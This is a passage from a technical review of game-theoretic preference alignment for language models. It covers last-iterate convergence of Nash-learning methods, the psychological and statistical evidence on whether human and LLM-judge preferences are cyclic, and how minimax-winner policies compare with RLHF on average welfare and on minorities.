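The second experiment used Ant-v3, a simulated four-legged robot on a flat plane. The preference depends on where the robot ends up. A trajectory loses to those that end up to 45 degrees ahead of it around the starting point, and trajectories that end further out do better, up to a distance of 10. The exact minimax winner is hard to compute, but the symmetry of the rule suggests a policy that ends in every direction equally often, well away from the starting point.

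In all ten runs, the robot's final positions traced out a circle of radius 10 over training. The researchers describe the robot as "continuously sweeping out full circles", which suggests that at any one time the policy headed in roughly one direction, and that this direction slowly rotated. An opponent that knew the current direction could then win the angular comparison nearly every time by ending slightly ahead. The circle looks much like the rock-paper-scissors spiral, and it is evidence only about the average policy.

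This experiment also doesn't fully match the theorem. In the preference code that Swamy and colleagues print, two trajectories that both end more than 10 units out each get the full score for distance. One side's gain is then no longer the other side's loss, so the antisymmetry that the proof needs doesn't hold exactly.

### A penalty that stops the circling

Munos and colleagues make the last policy converge by changing the game. Each player pays a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π₀, so the first player's payoff is

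P(π beats π') − τ × KL(π, π₀) + τ × KL(π', π₀).

This game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

π(y) proportional to π₀(y) × exp(P(y beats π)/τ).

It is the same formula as IPO's, with the policy itself in place of the fixed opponent. As usual, the penalty is also meant to keep the policy where the learned model is accurate.

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, first mixes the current policy with the reference policy. The mixture is proportional to πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) × π₀(y)^(ητ), which shifts the current policy slightly towards the reference. Nash-MD then applies the multiplicative update to this mixture, which also serves as the opponent. Munos and colleagues prove that after T rounds the last policy is within a KL divergence of 8/(τ²(T+1)) of the equilibrium. In their language-model version, the developer directly sets the weight of the reference policy in the opponent, from 0 (self-play) to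 1 (training against the fixed reference policy).

However, the equilibrium of the new game is no longer the minimax winner. In the earlier a, b, c example, with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.5, the equilibrium policy picks a, b and c with probabilities of about 0.29, 0.41 and 0.30. It wins 57% of its comparisons with a and 56% with c, but only 41% with b. The untrained uniform policy already wins 40% against b, so training has hardly improved the worst case. With τ = 0.1, the probabilities are about 0.34, 0.47 and 0.19, and the worst-case win rate rises to 47%.

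A weaker guarantee survives. If π* is the equilibrium, neither player can gain by leaving it, which implies that

P(π* beats π') ≥ 50% − τ × (KL(π', π₀) − KL(π*, π₀)).

The policy therefore wins at least half its comparisons with any opponent that stays as close to the reference policy as it does. An opponent further from the reference policy can win more than half. With language models, an opponent may be much further away, because one that always gives the same answer has a KL divergence from the reference policy equal to minus the log-probability of that answer under the reference policy. For a long answer this can exceed 100, and with τ = 0.01 the bound then gives no guarantee.

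Making τ smaller brings the equilibrium closer to the minimax winner, but it weakens the convergence bound. The bound guarantees a KL divergence below 0.01 after about 3,200 rounds of Nash-MD with τ = 0.5, and after about 80,000 with τ = 0.1.

### Getting back to the minimax winner

Several later methods aim to make the last policy converge to the minimax winner of the original game. They either move the reference policy during training or use a form of look-ahead.

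Wang and colleagues' magnetic preference optimisation (MPO) and Liu and colleagues' COMAL both solve the penalised game, make the solution the new reference policy, and solve the game again. The penalty then discourages movement away from the latest solution instead of the starting model. Once the reference is a minimax winner, solving the game again returns the same policy, so the process can stop there. Both papers prove that each exact solution is at least as close to a minimax winner as the one before. Progress can be slow. In the a, b, c example with τ = 0.5, a second round raises the worst-case win rate from 41% to 43%.

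*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) adds a look-ahead to each update. It takes a trial step, measures each response's win rate against the trial policy, then returns to the starting point and uses those win rates to take the real step. This counteracts the spiral because the policy responds to where its opponent is going. In the rock-paper-scissors run, the KL divergence from the minimax winner starts at 0.057. One ordinary update raises it to 0.072, while a look-ahead update of the same size lowers it to 0.045. EGPO also uses a fixed penalty, which the developer can make small enough to get as close to the minimax winner as required.

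Optimistic methods avoid the extra measurement by using the previous round's win rates to predict the next round's. Zhang and colleagues apply this idea in optimistic Nash policy optimisation (ONPO). They prove that the average policy's error shrinks like 1/T instead of 1/√T. They also prove that the last policy converges, although Zhou and colleagues' comparison of methods lists ONPO as having no such guarantee. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for the last policy under optimistic multiplicative weights.

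| Method | What the last policy reaches | Main condition in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | penalised equilibrium, error about 1/T | exact win rates |
| EGPO | penalised equilibrium, error shrinks by a constant factor each round | step size below 1/(2 × number of responses) |
| MPO | minimax winner, no stated rate | the method solves each penalised game before moving the reference |
| COMAL | minimax winner, no stated rate | some minimax winner uses every response the initial policy can give |
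| ONPO | minimax winner, error shrinks by a constant factor each round | only one minimax winner exists |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | minimax winner, error shrinks by a constant factor after an initial phase | some minimax winner uses every possible response |

Language models are unlikely to meet several of these conditions. A model gives some probability to almost any string of words, including nonsense that loses to every sensible answer. A minimax winner gives no probability to such nonsense, so the condition for COMAL and for optimistic multiplicative weights fails. The condition for ONPO fails if two rewordings of an answer are equally good, because a minimax winner can split probability between them in any proportion, so there are many minimax winners. EGPO's step size becomes tiny when there are many possible responses, which also shrinks its progress per round. The methods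 may still work when these conditions fail, but the proofs then don't apply.

Liu and colleagues say that MPO's theory requires the developer to solve each penalised game exactly before moving the reference, while their own theory allows approximate solutions. Wang and colleagues, however, say that they extend their analysis to approximate solutions too. In practice, both methods move the reference after a fixed number of rounds, because it is hard to tell when a large model has reached an equilibrium.

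Results on small problems mostly agree with the theory. In Liu and colleagues' three-response test, COMAL was the only method that reached the minimax winner. INPO, which solves the penalised game with a fixed reference, converged to a different point. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, EGPO's error fell by a constant factor each round. Its advantage was greatest with the smallest penalty they tried, 0.01. With larger penalties, ordinary mirror descent did about as well, so a strong enough penalty seems to damp the circling without look-ahead.

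Most of these guarantees assume exact win rates, whereas a developer sees individual comparisons. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) explains that if each player sees only its own result, the average policy's error can shrink like t^(−1/2) after t comparisons, but the best rate that can hold with high probability for the last policy is t^(−1/4). Halving the error then takes 16 times as many comparisons, instead of four times as many. The paper shows that the last policy can also achieve t^(−1/2) if the learner sees which option the opponent chose, as it can in preference training because the developer has both responses. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) improves the result so that the error's dependence on the number of options is also close to optimal. Both papers study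 games with a fixed list of options, which are far from a neural network generating text.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives a mirror descent method whose last policy converges at a rate that depends on how far the preferences depart from an additive structure, such as a difference between two scores. To get this rate, the developer has to set the step size based on the size of that departure, which is normally unknown.

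Language models are also trained for far fewer rounds than these theorems assume. Liu and colleagues trained for 18 rounds and updated the reference policy every six, so COMAL solved three penalised games, each only approximately. For ONPO, the bound on the average policy's error after three rounds is above 1, the largest possible error, even with only two possible responses and equal starting probabilities. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a run of that length.

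## How often are preferences really cyclic?

Self-play can beat a reward model on cyclic preferences only if raters have such preferences. A cycle in preference data can come from one person whose own choices are cyclic, from majority votes among people who each rank the options consistently, or from an AI judge used in place of people. It can also arise by chance when there are too few votes.

### Majorities of consistent people

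Suppose three raters rank the responses a, b and c. One ranks them a, b, c, another b, c, a, and the last c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) uses this example, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, to show that majority voting can create a cycle even when no voter's own preferences are cyclic. In this example, the preference function of a randomly drawn rater is cyclic, with a 67% win rate at each step, and no reward model can reproduce it. So the argument for win-rate methods relies on disagreement among raters and doesn't require any of them to be irrational.

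However, consistent raters can produce only fairly mild cycles. A rater who ranks three responses can agree with at most two of the statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", so the three win rates across such raters add up to at most 2. Regenwetter and colleagues use an equivalent condition called the triangle inequality. The examples that researchers use to study self-play exceed this limit. In Swamy and colleagues' a, b, c example, the win rates are 0.7, 1 and 1, which add up to 2.7. A rater with a cyclic preference agrees with all three statements, so at least 70% of raters would need cyclic preferences to produce that total. Liu and colleagues' test problem has a total of 2.6, which would require at least 60% of raters to have cyclic preferences.

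The limit also restricts how much a policy can gain by randomising. In a three-way cycle, each response loses to only one other. If the raters are consistent, at least one of the three majorities is no larger than two-thirds, so the losing response in that pair still wins at least a third of the comparisons. The minimax winner raises the worst-case win rate from at least a third to a half.

How often majorities form a cycle depends on how opinions are distributed. If each rater is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three responses, three raters produce a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%, and a very large number of raters produces one 8.8% of the time. Real opinions are not spread evenly, and some patterns of disagreement rule out cycles. Suppose the responses are short, medium and long, and each rater prefers whichever is closest to an ideal length. Nobody then ranks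 the medium response last, so everyone who prefers short to medium also prefers short to long. If a majority prefers short to medium, a majority must also prefer short to long, which rules out a cycle where short beats medium, medium beats long and long beats short. The same reasoning rules out the reverse cycle. Majority cycles therefore need people to disagree about more than one thing, such as length, tone and accuracy. Such disagreement is plausible for a chatbot's answers, but that doesn't tell us how common cycles are.

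Psychologists have collected many data sets in which a group of people compare the same options in pairs. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 of them, including data from Kenneth May's 1954 study of intransitivity. In 12, the group's choices fell outside what any mixture of consistent rankings could produce. The departure was statistically significant in only four, and a 5% false-positive rate could produce about five. This is evidence that individual cycles are not needed to explain the group data, but not evidence against majority cycles, because the choices of Condorcet's three voters would pass the same test.

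### How noise imitates cycles

Small samples can make preferences look cyclic when they aren't. Suppose raters truly prefer a to b, b to c and a to c, each by 55% to 45%, and a developer collects 25 independent votes on each pair. For each pair, the sample majority matches the true majority with a probability q of about 69%. The three results form a cycle if only the result for a and c is wrong, which has probability q²(1 − q), or if only that result is right, which has probability q(1 − q)². These add up to q(1 − q), so about 21% of such triples would look cyclic.

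| Votes on each pair | False cycles if the true split is 55–45 | False cycles if the true split is 70–30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 21% |
| 5 | 24% | 14% |
| 25 | 21% | 2% |
| 101 | 13% | under 0.01% |
| 401 | 2% | under 0.01% |

False cycles are also common when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. If a beats b 55% of the time and b beats c 55% of the time, the model implies that a beats c about 60% of the time. With 25 votes on each pair, the majority results form a cycle in about 15% of such triples.

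A real cycle is also easy to miss. If raters prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each 55% of the time, the majority votes form a cycle in only 36% of samples with 25 votes per pair. When votes are close, a cycle in the majority votes is therefore weak evidence of a real one. A developer who finds that a fifth of all triples are cyclic learns almost nothing about whether raters have cyclic preferences, because purely random votes would make a quarter of triples cyclic.

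### One person's choices

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) contains the best-known evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences. Tversky built five gambles, a to e, in which the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance as a shaded part of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to see. Tversky expected some people to ignore them and choose the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other, but to choose the better odds when the gambles were far apart. Someone who follows this rule prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a.

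Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each made every comparison 20 times. One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that if someone usually chooses x over y and y over z, they also usually choose x over z. By his test, the violation was statistically significant for five. In interviews, the participants said they were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

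In a second experiment, Tversky had students choose between college applicants described by scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. He screened 36 people, kept 15, and built sets of applicants around the difference in ability at which each person's choices seemed to change. He found cycles in 30.7% of triples, while the best-fitting transitive model predicted 19.9%. Each person made each comparison only three times, so many cycles were bound to appear by chance, and the evidence for cyclic preferences is the excess over 19.9%.

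Tversky ran these experiments to find out whether reliable cycles could be produced at all. They can't show how common cycles are, and he says they were not meant to. The result also depended on the spacing of the gambles. When he gave another 36 students a short version of the screening test, 13 met his criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when he widened the gaps in probability.

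Tversky's theory gives a reason to expect some cycles outside the laboratory. Suppose a person compares two options one feature at a time, turns each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. Tversky proves that with three or more features, the resulting preferences are always transitive only if each advantage is proportional to the difference in subjective value. A person who ignores small differences breaks this condition. People could compare two chatbot answers feature by feature like this, first for accuracy and then for tone and length. But the theorem only shows that cycles exist somewhere among the possible options, not necessarily among the answers a model produces.

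Regenwetter and colleagues dispute that Tversky's participants had cyclic preferences. They describe a professor who meets a student three times a week and prefers whichever meeting place is nearer to the room where she has just taught. She ranks the places a, b, c on Mondays; b, c, a on Wednesdays; and c, a, b on Fridays. Over a term she chooses a over b, b over c and c over a, each two-thirds of the time. This violates weak stochastic transitivity although her preferences are consistent every day, just as three voters with consistent rankings can produce a cyclic majority in Condorcet's paradox.

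They therefore tested whether each of Tversky's participants could have been switching between consistent rankings. Six of the eight chose at rates outside the limits this allows, but only one departure was statistically significant. Part of the difference from Tversky's result comes from correcting his statistics. His test assumed a standard distribution that does not apply when a hypothesis consists of inequalities. Using the correct distribution, Iverson and Falmagne found in 1985 that only one of his violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Choices departed significantly from a mixture of consistent rankings in two of the 54 resulting data sets, both from the same person, which is no more than a 5% false-positive rate would produce.

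Their conclusion is better evidence that individuals are consistent than that reward models can represent their choices. A Bradley–Terry model always satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, so it can't represent the professor's choices averaged over the week. If a developer's records don't include the circumstances that determine a rater's ranking on a given day, the recorded preferences can be cyclic even if no rater is ever inconsistent. In that case the developer could also remove the cycle by recording those circumstances and fitting a separate reward for each.

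Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence against transitivity is "underwhelming" but rejects the test. If someone goes through all three comparisons 100 times, they might prefer a to b, b to c and c to a in 66 rounds, and the reverse of each in the other 34. Every round is cyclic, yet the triangle inequality holds because the overall choice rate is 66% for each of a over b, b over c and c over a, nearly the same as the professor's rates. Regenwetter and colleagues report that their test rejected 76.6% of data sets simulated from randomly chosen alternatives, but they drew those alternatives from outside the inequality's limits. That figure therefore doesn't measure how well the test detects cyclic preferences that stay within the limits, as these do.

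Birnbaum's remedy is to ask every question twice in each round and analyse the pattern of answers within that round. If a person's true preference stays fixed during a round and they make a mistake with probability e, their two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so a reversal rate of 32% implies an error rate of 20%. The researcher can then estimate how many of the cyclic patterns result from mistakes. Tversky's surviving data contain only totals for each pair, so nobody can apply this method to them. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), who support the mixture model, object that Birnbaum's tests of whether repeated choices are independent have unknown false-positive rates.

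Later experiments have somewhat strengthened the case for real individual cycles. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) based lotteries on a mathematical paradox. Suppose lottery X pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, Y pays 1, 6 or 8, and Z pays 3, 5 or 7. X pays more than Y, Y pays more than Z, and Z pays more than X, each in five of the nine possible combinations. A person who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more therefore has cyclic preferences. Butler and Pogrebna found that with suitable lotteries, a cycle can be the most common pattern of preference. Birnbaum reanalysed their data and argued that changing preferences and choice errors could explain this result. In their response, *Intransitive preferences or choice errors*, they accept his error model as logically coherent.

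*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to separate noise from preference. When people are nearly indifferent, they usually take longer to choose and make more mistakes. If cycles were mostly mistakes, most should include at least one slow choice. In two existing data sets, with 60 and 30 people, the average participant violated weak stochastic transitivity on 21% and 15% of the possible cycles, respectively. Of these violations, 54% in the first and 90% in the second involved only choices faster than the participant's median.

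This simple count doesn't exclude the professor, who might choose quickly every day. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' full method is stricter. They infer a preference for x over y only if, by every possible deadline, x has been chosen more often than y. One participant chose among three lotteries at rates of 65%, 90% and 60% around a cycle, and all three pairs met this condition. Another had rates of 55%, 80% and 60%, and one pair failed it. The first participant's rates also exceed the limit of 2 for consistent rankings, since they add up to 2.15, while the second's add up to 1.95. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no transitive model with noise can explain the cycles that pass their test. This assumes that stronger preferences produce faster choices. If the professor decides equally fast however far away the meeting places are, the method would wrongly classify her as cyclic.

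Both data sets come from experiments designed to study violations of transitivity, so 21% and 15% are not estimates for ordinary choices. Together, the studies make it likely that some people have cyclic preferences over some carefully constructed gambles, but they give little reason to think such cycles are common when people compare pieces of text.

### AI judges

*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured cycles in the preferences of a language-model judge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated several responses to each of 100 prompts, and a larger model, Qwen3-14B, compared the responses in pairs. Each prompt came with a checklist of requirements. In one version the judge read the whole checklist and gave an overall preference, and in the other it judged each item separately.

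Zhang and colleagues counted the prompts with a cycle of any length and the prompts where no response beat all the others. The two counts can differ because a cycle among weak responses doesn't affect which response is best. Both judges often had cyclic preferences once there were enough responses to compare. Splitting the checklist into items reduced both problems but eliminated neither. They say this echoes a finding in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025).

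It makes sense that splitting the checklist into separate items reduces cycles. Suppose a judge ranks responses consistently on accuracy, on clarity and on tone, and prefers whichever response in a pair wins on at least two of the three. Its overall preferences can still be cyclic, as in Condorcet's paradox with items in place of voters, because it combines the items separately for each pair. A judge that scored each response on every item and added up the scores could not produce a cycle. The cycles that remain within a single item must have another explanation, either real inconsistency in the judge or noise.

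The share of prompts with a cycle is hard to interpret without knowing how often noise alone would produce one. If a judge chose at random, 62.5% of prompts with four responses would contain a cycle, and with eight responses nearly all would. Even a fairly reliable judge produces many cycles by accident. Eight responses contain 56 triples, so if only 2% of triples looked cyclic because of random errors, the average prompt would have about one. Zhang and colleagues average five scores for each comparison and show the responses in both orders, which reduces noise and the judge's bias towards one position. But they don't compare the measured rates with those of a judge that has no cyclic preferences but makes random errors. Their experiment therefore shows that a developer who uses such a judge will get cyclic labels, but not how many of the cycles would remain with more samples.

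The cycles that remain matter for training because the policy learns from the judge's preferences. They are not evidence that people have cyclic preferences, since a judge may have cyclic preferences over three responses that every human would rank in the same order.

### What a convincing test needs

The usual training data can't show how often human preferences between language-model responses are cyclic. If a data set contains only two responses to each prompt, there is no third response to complete a cycle. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors ranked several responses at once, but a ranking can't record a cycle in one person's preferences. Majority cycles would show up only if several contractors ranked the same responses. A preference model fitted to either kind of data may still predict cycles, but without labels on all three pairs, a developer can't tell whether those cycles are real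 or come from estimation error.

A direct test for cycles needs at least three responses to the same prompt and repeated, independent labels on all three pairs. Closer votes require more labels. Suppose a researcher picks one triple and one direction of the cycle in advance, and claims a cycle only if all three majorities are significant at the 5% level. To detect a real cycle 80% of the time, the researcher needs about 80 labels per pair if each majority is two-thirds, as in Condorcet's example, and nearly 1,000 if each is 55%.

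With many triples, a researcher can use fewer labels on each and compare the total number of cycles with the number that the best-fitting transitive model would produce, rather than with zero. Testing individual triples that look cyclic requires fresh labels, because noise in the original votes helped to select them.

Telling individual cycles from majority cycles requires the same people to judge all three pairs, and each person to judge each pair more than once in a short period. If different groups judge different pairs, differences between the groups can produce a cycle that no single group would show. Regenwetter and colleagues also recommend letting people say they have no preference. A forced choice between two equally good options produces a split near 50–50, which is where false cycles are most common.

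The test should also compare individual responses, because win rates between whole models can be cyclic even when preferences between responses are not. Suppose X, Y and Z in the lottery example were three language models and the numbers were the quality of their answers. Each model would beat the next 56% of the time, forming a cycle. Yet every answer has a fixed score, and a policy that always gave the answer worth 9 would never lose.

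## Is the minimax winner the right answer to a cycle?

When preferences are cyclic, a majority prefers some other response to any one the developer chooses, so the developer needs a rule for choosing a policy. The best support for the minimax winner is a theorem that bounds how much average satisfaction a policy can lose when the developer sees only comparisons. The minimax winner does much less for minorities, and it sometimes randomises between answers when people would rather have a single one.

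### Properties from voting theory

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) defends the minimax winner on the grounds that it has properties voting theorists want in a voting rule. The paper's main example has no cycle. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three people rank blue first, then red, then green. A majority prefers blue to each of the other colours, so the minimax winner is always blue. But red wins seven of its ten pairwise votes, while blue wins six and green two, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives red the highest score.

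Green causes this reversal. Without it, blue beats red by three votes to two and gets the higher score. Adding green helps red because all five people prefer red to green, though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. The minimax winner doesn't have this problem, because it stays unbeaten when a response it never picks is removed. In a real cycle, though, a third response does affect the minimax winner. In the earlier a, b, c example, it picks a and b equally often, but without c it would always pick a.

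Red is a defensible choice, though Maura-Rivero and colleagues call it counterintuitive. Two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last. If a first choice is worth 1 to each person, a second choice 0.5 and a last choice 0, red is worth 0.7 on average and blue 0.6.

If two groups of raters have the same minimax winner, merging the groups preserves it. The margins in the merged group are weighted averages of the margins in the two groups, so a policy that is unbeaten in both groups is also unbeaten in the merged one. Brandl and colleagues relied on this property in their 2016 argument for maximal lotteries. Average win rates have the same property, so it is no reason to prefer the minimax winner to a reward model.

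Exact copies of a response don't affect the minimax winner's choice between different answers, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can, however close they are. If raters split exactly evenly between a and b, any mixture of the two is a minimax winner. If we then add a lightly edited version of a that wins 50.1% of its comparisons with each, the only minimax winner always gives the edited version. The effect is milder in the three-response cycle, where a slightly better version of a takes over a's share of about 5/12, and b and c roughly keep theirs.

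Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that the minimax winner has to mix responses exactly when no response beats all the others. Without ties, such a mix includes at least three responses. They also show that if a fixed number of labelers, at least three, each rank n responses at random, the majority votes become almost certain to contain a cycle as n grows. The chance that one response beats all the others falls roughly like 1/√n with three labelers and like 1/n with an even number. They conclude that Nash learning is likely to keep a variety of responses where RLHF would collapse to one.

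That conclusion depends heavily on the random rankings. In the theorem's simplest case, every ranking is equally likely, so the population splits evenly on every pair and has no cyclic preferences. The cycles then come entirely from the small number of labelers. The theorem also allows some responses to be more popular than others, but only within fixed limits.

### How much average welfare can a policy lose?

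Comparisons show which response a person prefers, but not how much better off it makes them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average utility a training method can lose for this reason. They assume that person i gets a utility uᵢ(y) between 0 and 1 from response y, and has a personal Bradley–Terry model:

probability that i prefers y to y' = σ(s × (uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(y'))).

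Here σ is the logistic function, and s sets how reliably people choose the response that is better for them. Everyone has the same s, but their utilities can differ in any way, so majorities can still be cyclic.

A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, in the worst case over populations and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the utility they could have had. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning is

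D = (s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s)).

They also prove that no method can guarantee a lower distortion for every number of responses if each person gives only one comparison.

The upper bound has a short proof that works whether or not the preferences are cyclic. As the difference in utility between two responses grows, a person's margin between them rises at a rate of s/2 at first and then more slowly, reaching M = (1 − exp(−s))/(1 + exp(−s)) when the difference is 1. So the margin of y over y' is at most (s/2) × u(y) − M × u(y'). Averaged over people and responses, the margin of a policy π over the highest-utility policy π* is at most (s/2) × U(π) − M × U(π*), where U is average utility. If π is the minimax winner, it loses to no policy, so its margin over π* is at least zero. Therefore U(π*)/U(π) is at most (s/2)/M, which equals D.

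An example shows why no method can do better. Let s be log 99, about 4.6, so that a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99% of comparisons. Suppose 1% of people get a utility of 1 from response a and 0 from every other response, while the remaining 99% get 0 from response a and about 0.0043 from each of the others. Every pair of responses then splits evenly, so no method can tell from the comparisons which response is a. The average utility is 0.01 for response a and about 0.0043 for each of the others. If there are many responses, a method will almost always pick one of the others, whose average utility is lower by a factor of about 2.34, which is D for this value of s.

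Gölz and colleagues consider a worst-case distortion of 2.34 quite reasonable. The example also shows a weakness of distortion as a measure, because the utility lost is less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Distortion is a ratio of utilities, so it depends on where the scale starts, even though comparisons depend only on differences in utility.

Gölz and colleagues first consider RLHF with no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy. Training then picks the response with the highest Borda score. They prove that this response's distortion is at most D² and, for large s, at least about s, which is twice the distortion of Nash learning. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their model.

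| s | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

All the bounds are lower when people choose less reliably, because noisy choices carry information about how strongly people feel. Someone who barely cares chooses almost at random, but if people always picked the better response, their choices wouldn't show how much better it is.

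RLHF does much worse when a KL limit keeps the policy near the reference policy. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with s, while the distortion of Nash learning is still D. Suppose again that s = 4.6, and that 95% of people get a utility of 1 from response c, 0.22 from a and 0 from b, while the other 5% get 1 from b and 0 from a and c. The developer draws the responses for each comparison at random, with c a hundred times as likely to be drawn as either a or b, so almost all comparisons involve c. Response b wins 5.9% of its comparisons with c and a wins 5.1%, so the reward model scores b above a. But a would win 70% of comparisons with b, and its average utility is 0.21, against 0.05 for b.

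This wouldn't matter if the policy could choose c. But suppose the reference policy picks a and b equally often and produces c so rarely that the KL limit prevents the trained policy from choosing it. RLHF then moves the policy towards b, while Nash learning moves it towards a because it uses the direct preference between a and b. With s = 10, a population built in the same way can lose a factor of about 500.

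The construction requires the compared responses to come from a very different distribution from the reference policy. When the two distributions are the same, Gölz and colleagues have proved only a milder gap, of about s against s/2, and they leave open how bad RLHF can be. They also show that the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in that case, but it still has to learn the preference for each pair, and in the example only about one comparison in 200 is between a and b.

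The theorem assumes a single prompt, a finite list of responses, and a policy that can represent any distribution over them. Its guarantee applies only to the exact solution of the game, not to a policy that is still circling the minimax winner when training stops. If training uses the usual KL penalty instead of a fixed KL limit, the guarantee compares the trained policy only with policies that are no further from the reference than it is.

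### Strong feelings and bare majorities

The minimax winner can give too little weight to strong preferences, even with only two responses. With s = 4.6, suppose 60% of people get a utility of 0.35 from a and 0 from b, while 40% get 1 from b and 0 from a. Response a wins 50.4% of comparisons, so the minimax winner always picks it. The average utility is then 0.21, although b would give 0.40.

A reward model trained on the same comparisons would also score answer a higher. Halpern and colleagues explain that unless choice probabilities rise linearly with utility, two populations can have identical win rates but different average utilities. The problem is therefore more with the data than with the minimax winner, and the remedy is to collect more information. They describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each person, or a choice of the best of three responses,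 are enough to recover the missing information. Response times can also help show how strongly someone prefers an answer.

A more direct objection to the minimax winner is that it can ignore minorities. If 51% of people always prefer a to b and the other 49% always prefer b to a, the minimax winner always gives a. A KL penalty would soften this, as it does with a reward model.

Even in a cycle, where the minimax winner mixes responses, the proportions needn't match the group sizes. Suppose 49% of people rank three responses a, b, c, 26% rank them b, c, a, and 25% rank them c, a, b. The margins are 0.48 for a over b, 0.50 for b over c and 0.02 for c over a. The minimax winner therefore picks a 50% of the time, b 2% and c 48%. The second group is slightly larger than the third, but its favourite response almost never appears. If the first group grows to 51%, at the expense of the other two,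 a beats both other responses and the minimax winner always picks a. So a cycle doesn't reliably protect minorities, and a small change in group sizes can remove whatever protection it gives.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested what this means for particular groups, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person in the training data, and measured the trained policies' average utility on held-out ratings. For each of six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise, they compared each policy with the best fixed mixture of coffees for that group.

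The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.28 with Nash learning, compared with 1.12 for an untrained policy that picked the coffees uniformly at random. Nash learning raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups. Gölz and colleagues' theorem is about the population average, so this result doesn't contradict it.

Brodkey and colleagues' own method lets the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. It keeps a separate mixture for each group and combines the mixtures for a user who belongs to several. With enough data, no fixed policy beats it by a noticeable margin on average in any group, so each group gets the guarantee D. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the KL limit allows the policy to pick it, the group's distortion approaches 1. In the coffee study, the worst-group figure fell to 1.08. However, the method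 uses each user's group membership, which ordinary Nash learning does not. The study also has no reward-model baseline, so it can't show whether Nash learning treats groups better or worse than RLHF.

### One correct answer or a spread of opinions

In principle, a developer who wants to maximise average utility has no reason to randomise. The utility of a mixture is the average of the utilities of its parts, so it can't exceed that of the best single response. Randomising is insurance for when the developer can't tell from the comparisons which response is best.

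For a factual question, this protection may come with an occasional wrong answer. Raters might prefer a confident error to a dry but correct answer, the correct answer to a vague one, and the vague one to the error. The minimax winner then gives each of the three some of the time. A second study by Brodkey and colleagues shows how much poor answers can hurt a policy's results. A language model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen different personas. The uniform policy, which gave a third of its probability to two factually incorrect answers, did worse than Nash learning, with an average worst-group distortion of 1.74 compared with 1.36.

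If raters prefer the correct answer to every alternative, the minimax winner always gives that answer, so the problem comes from mistaken raters. A reward model doesn't solve this problem either, since it may rank the confident error first. A developer who can check the facts should do so instead of relying on preferences.

Randomising is easier to defend on questions of opinion. Halpern and colleagues say the mixture records the raters' unresolved disagreement. But each user sees only one answer and may not realise that another user would get a different one. An answer that set out the competing views might beat each one-sided answer, and the minimax winner would then always give that answer.

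Some researchers want a policy to go further and reproduce the spread of preferences, so that if 70% of people prefer a to b, it gives a 70% of the time. The minimax winner always gives a. Changing the payoff doesn't help much. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the highest-scoring response has a higher win rate against each opponent than any other response does. It is therefore the best reply to every opponent under any payoff that increases with the win rate, so the equilibrium always picks it.

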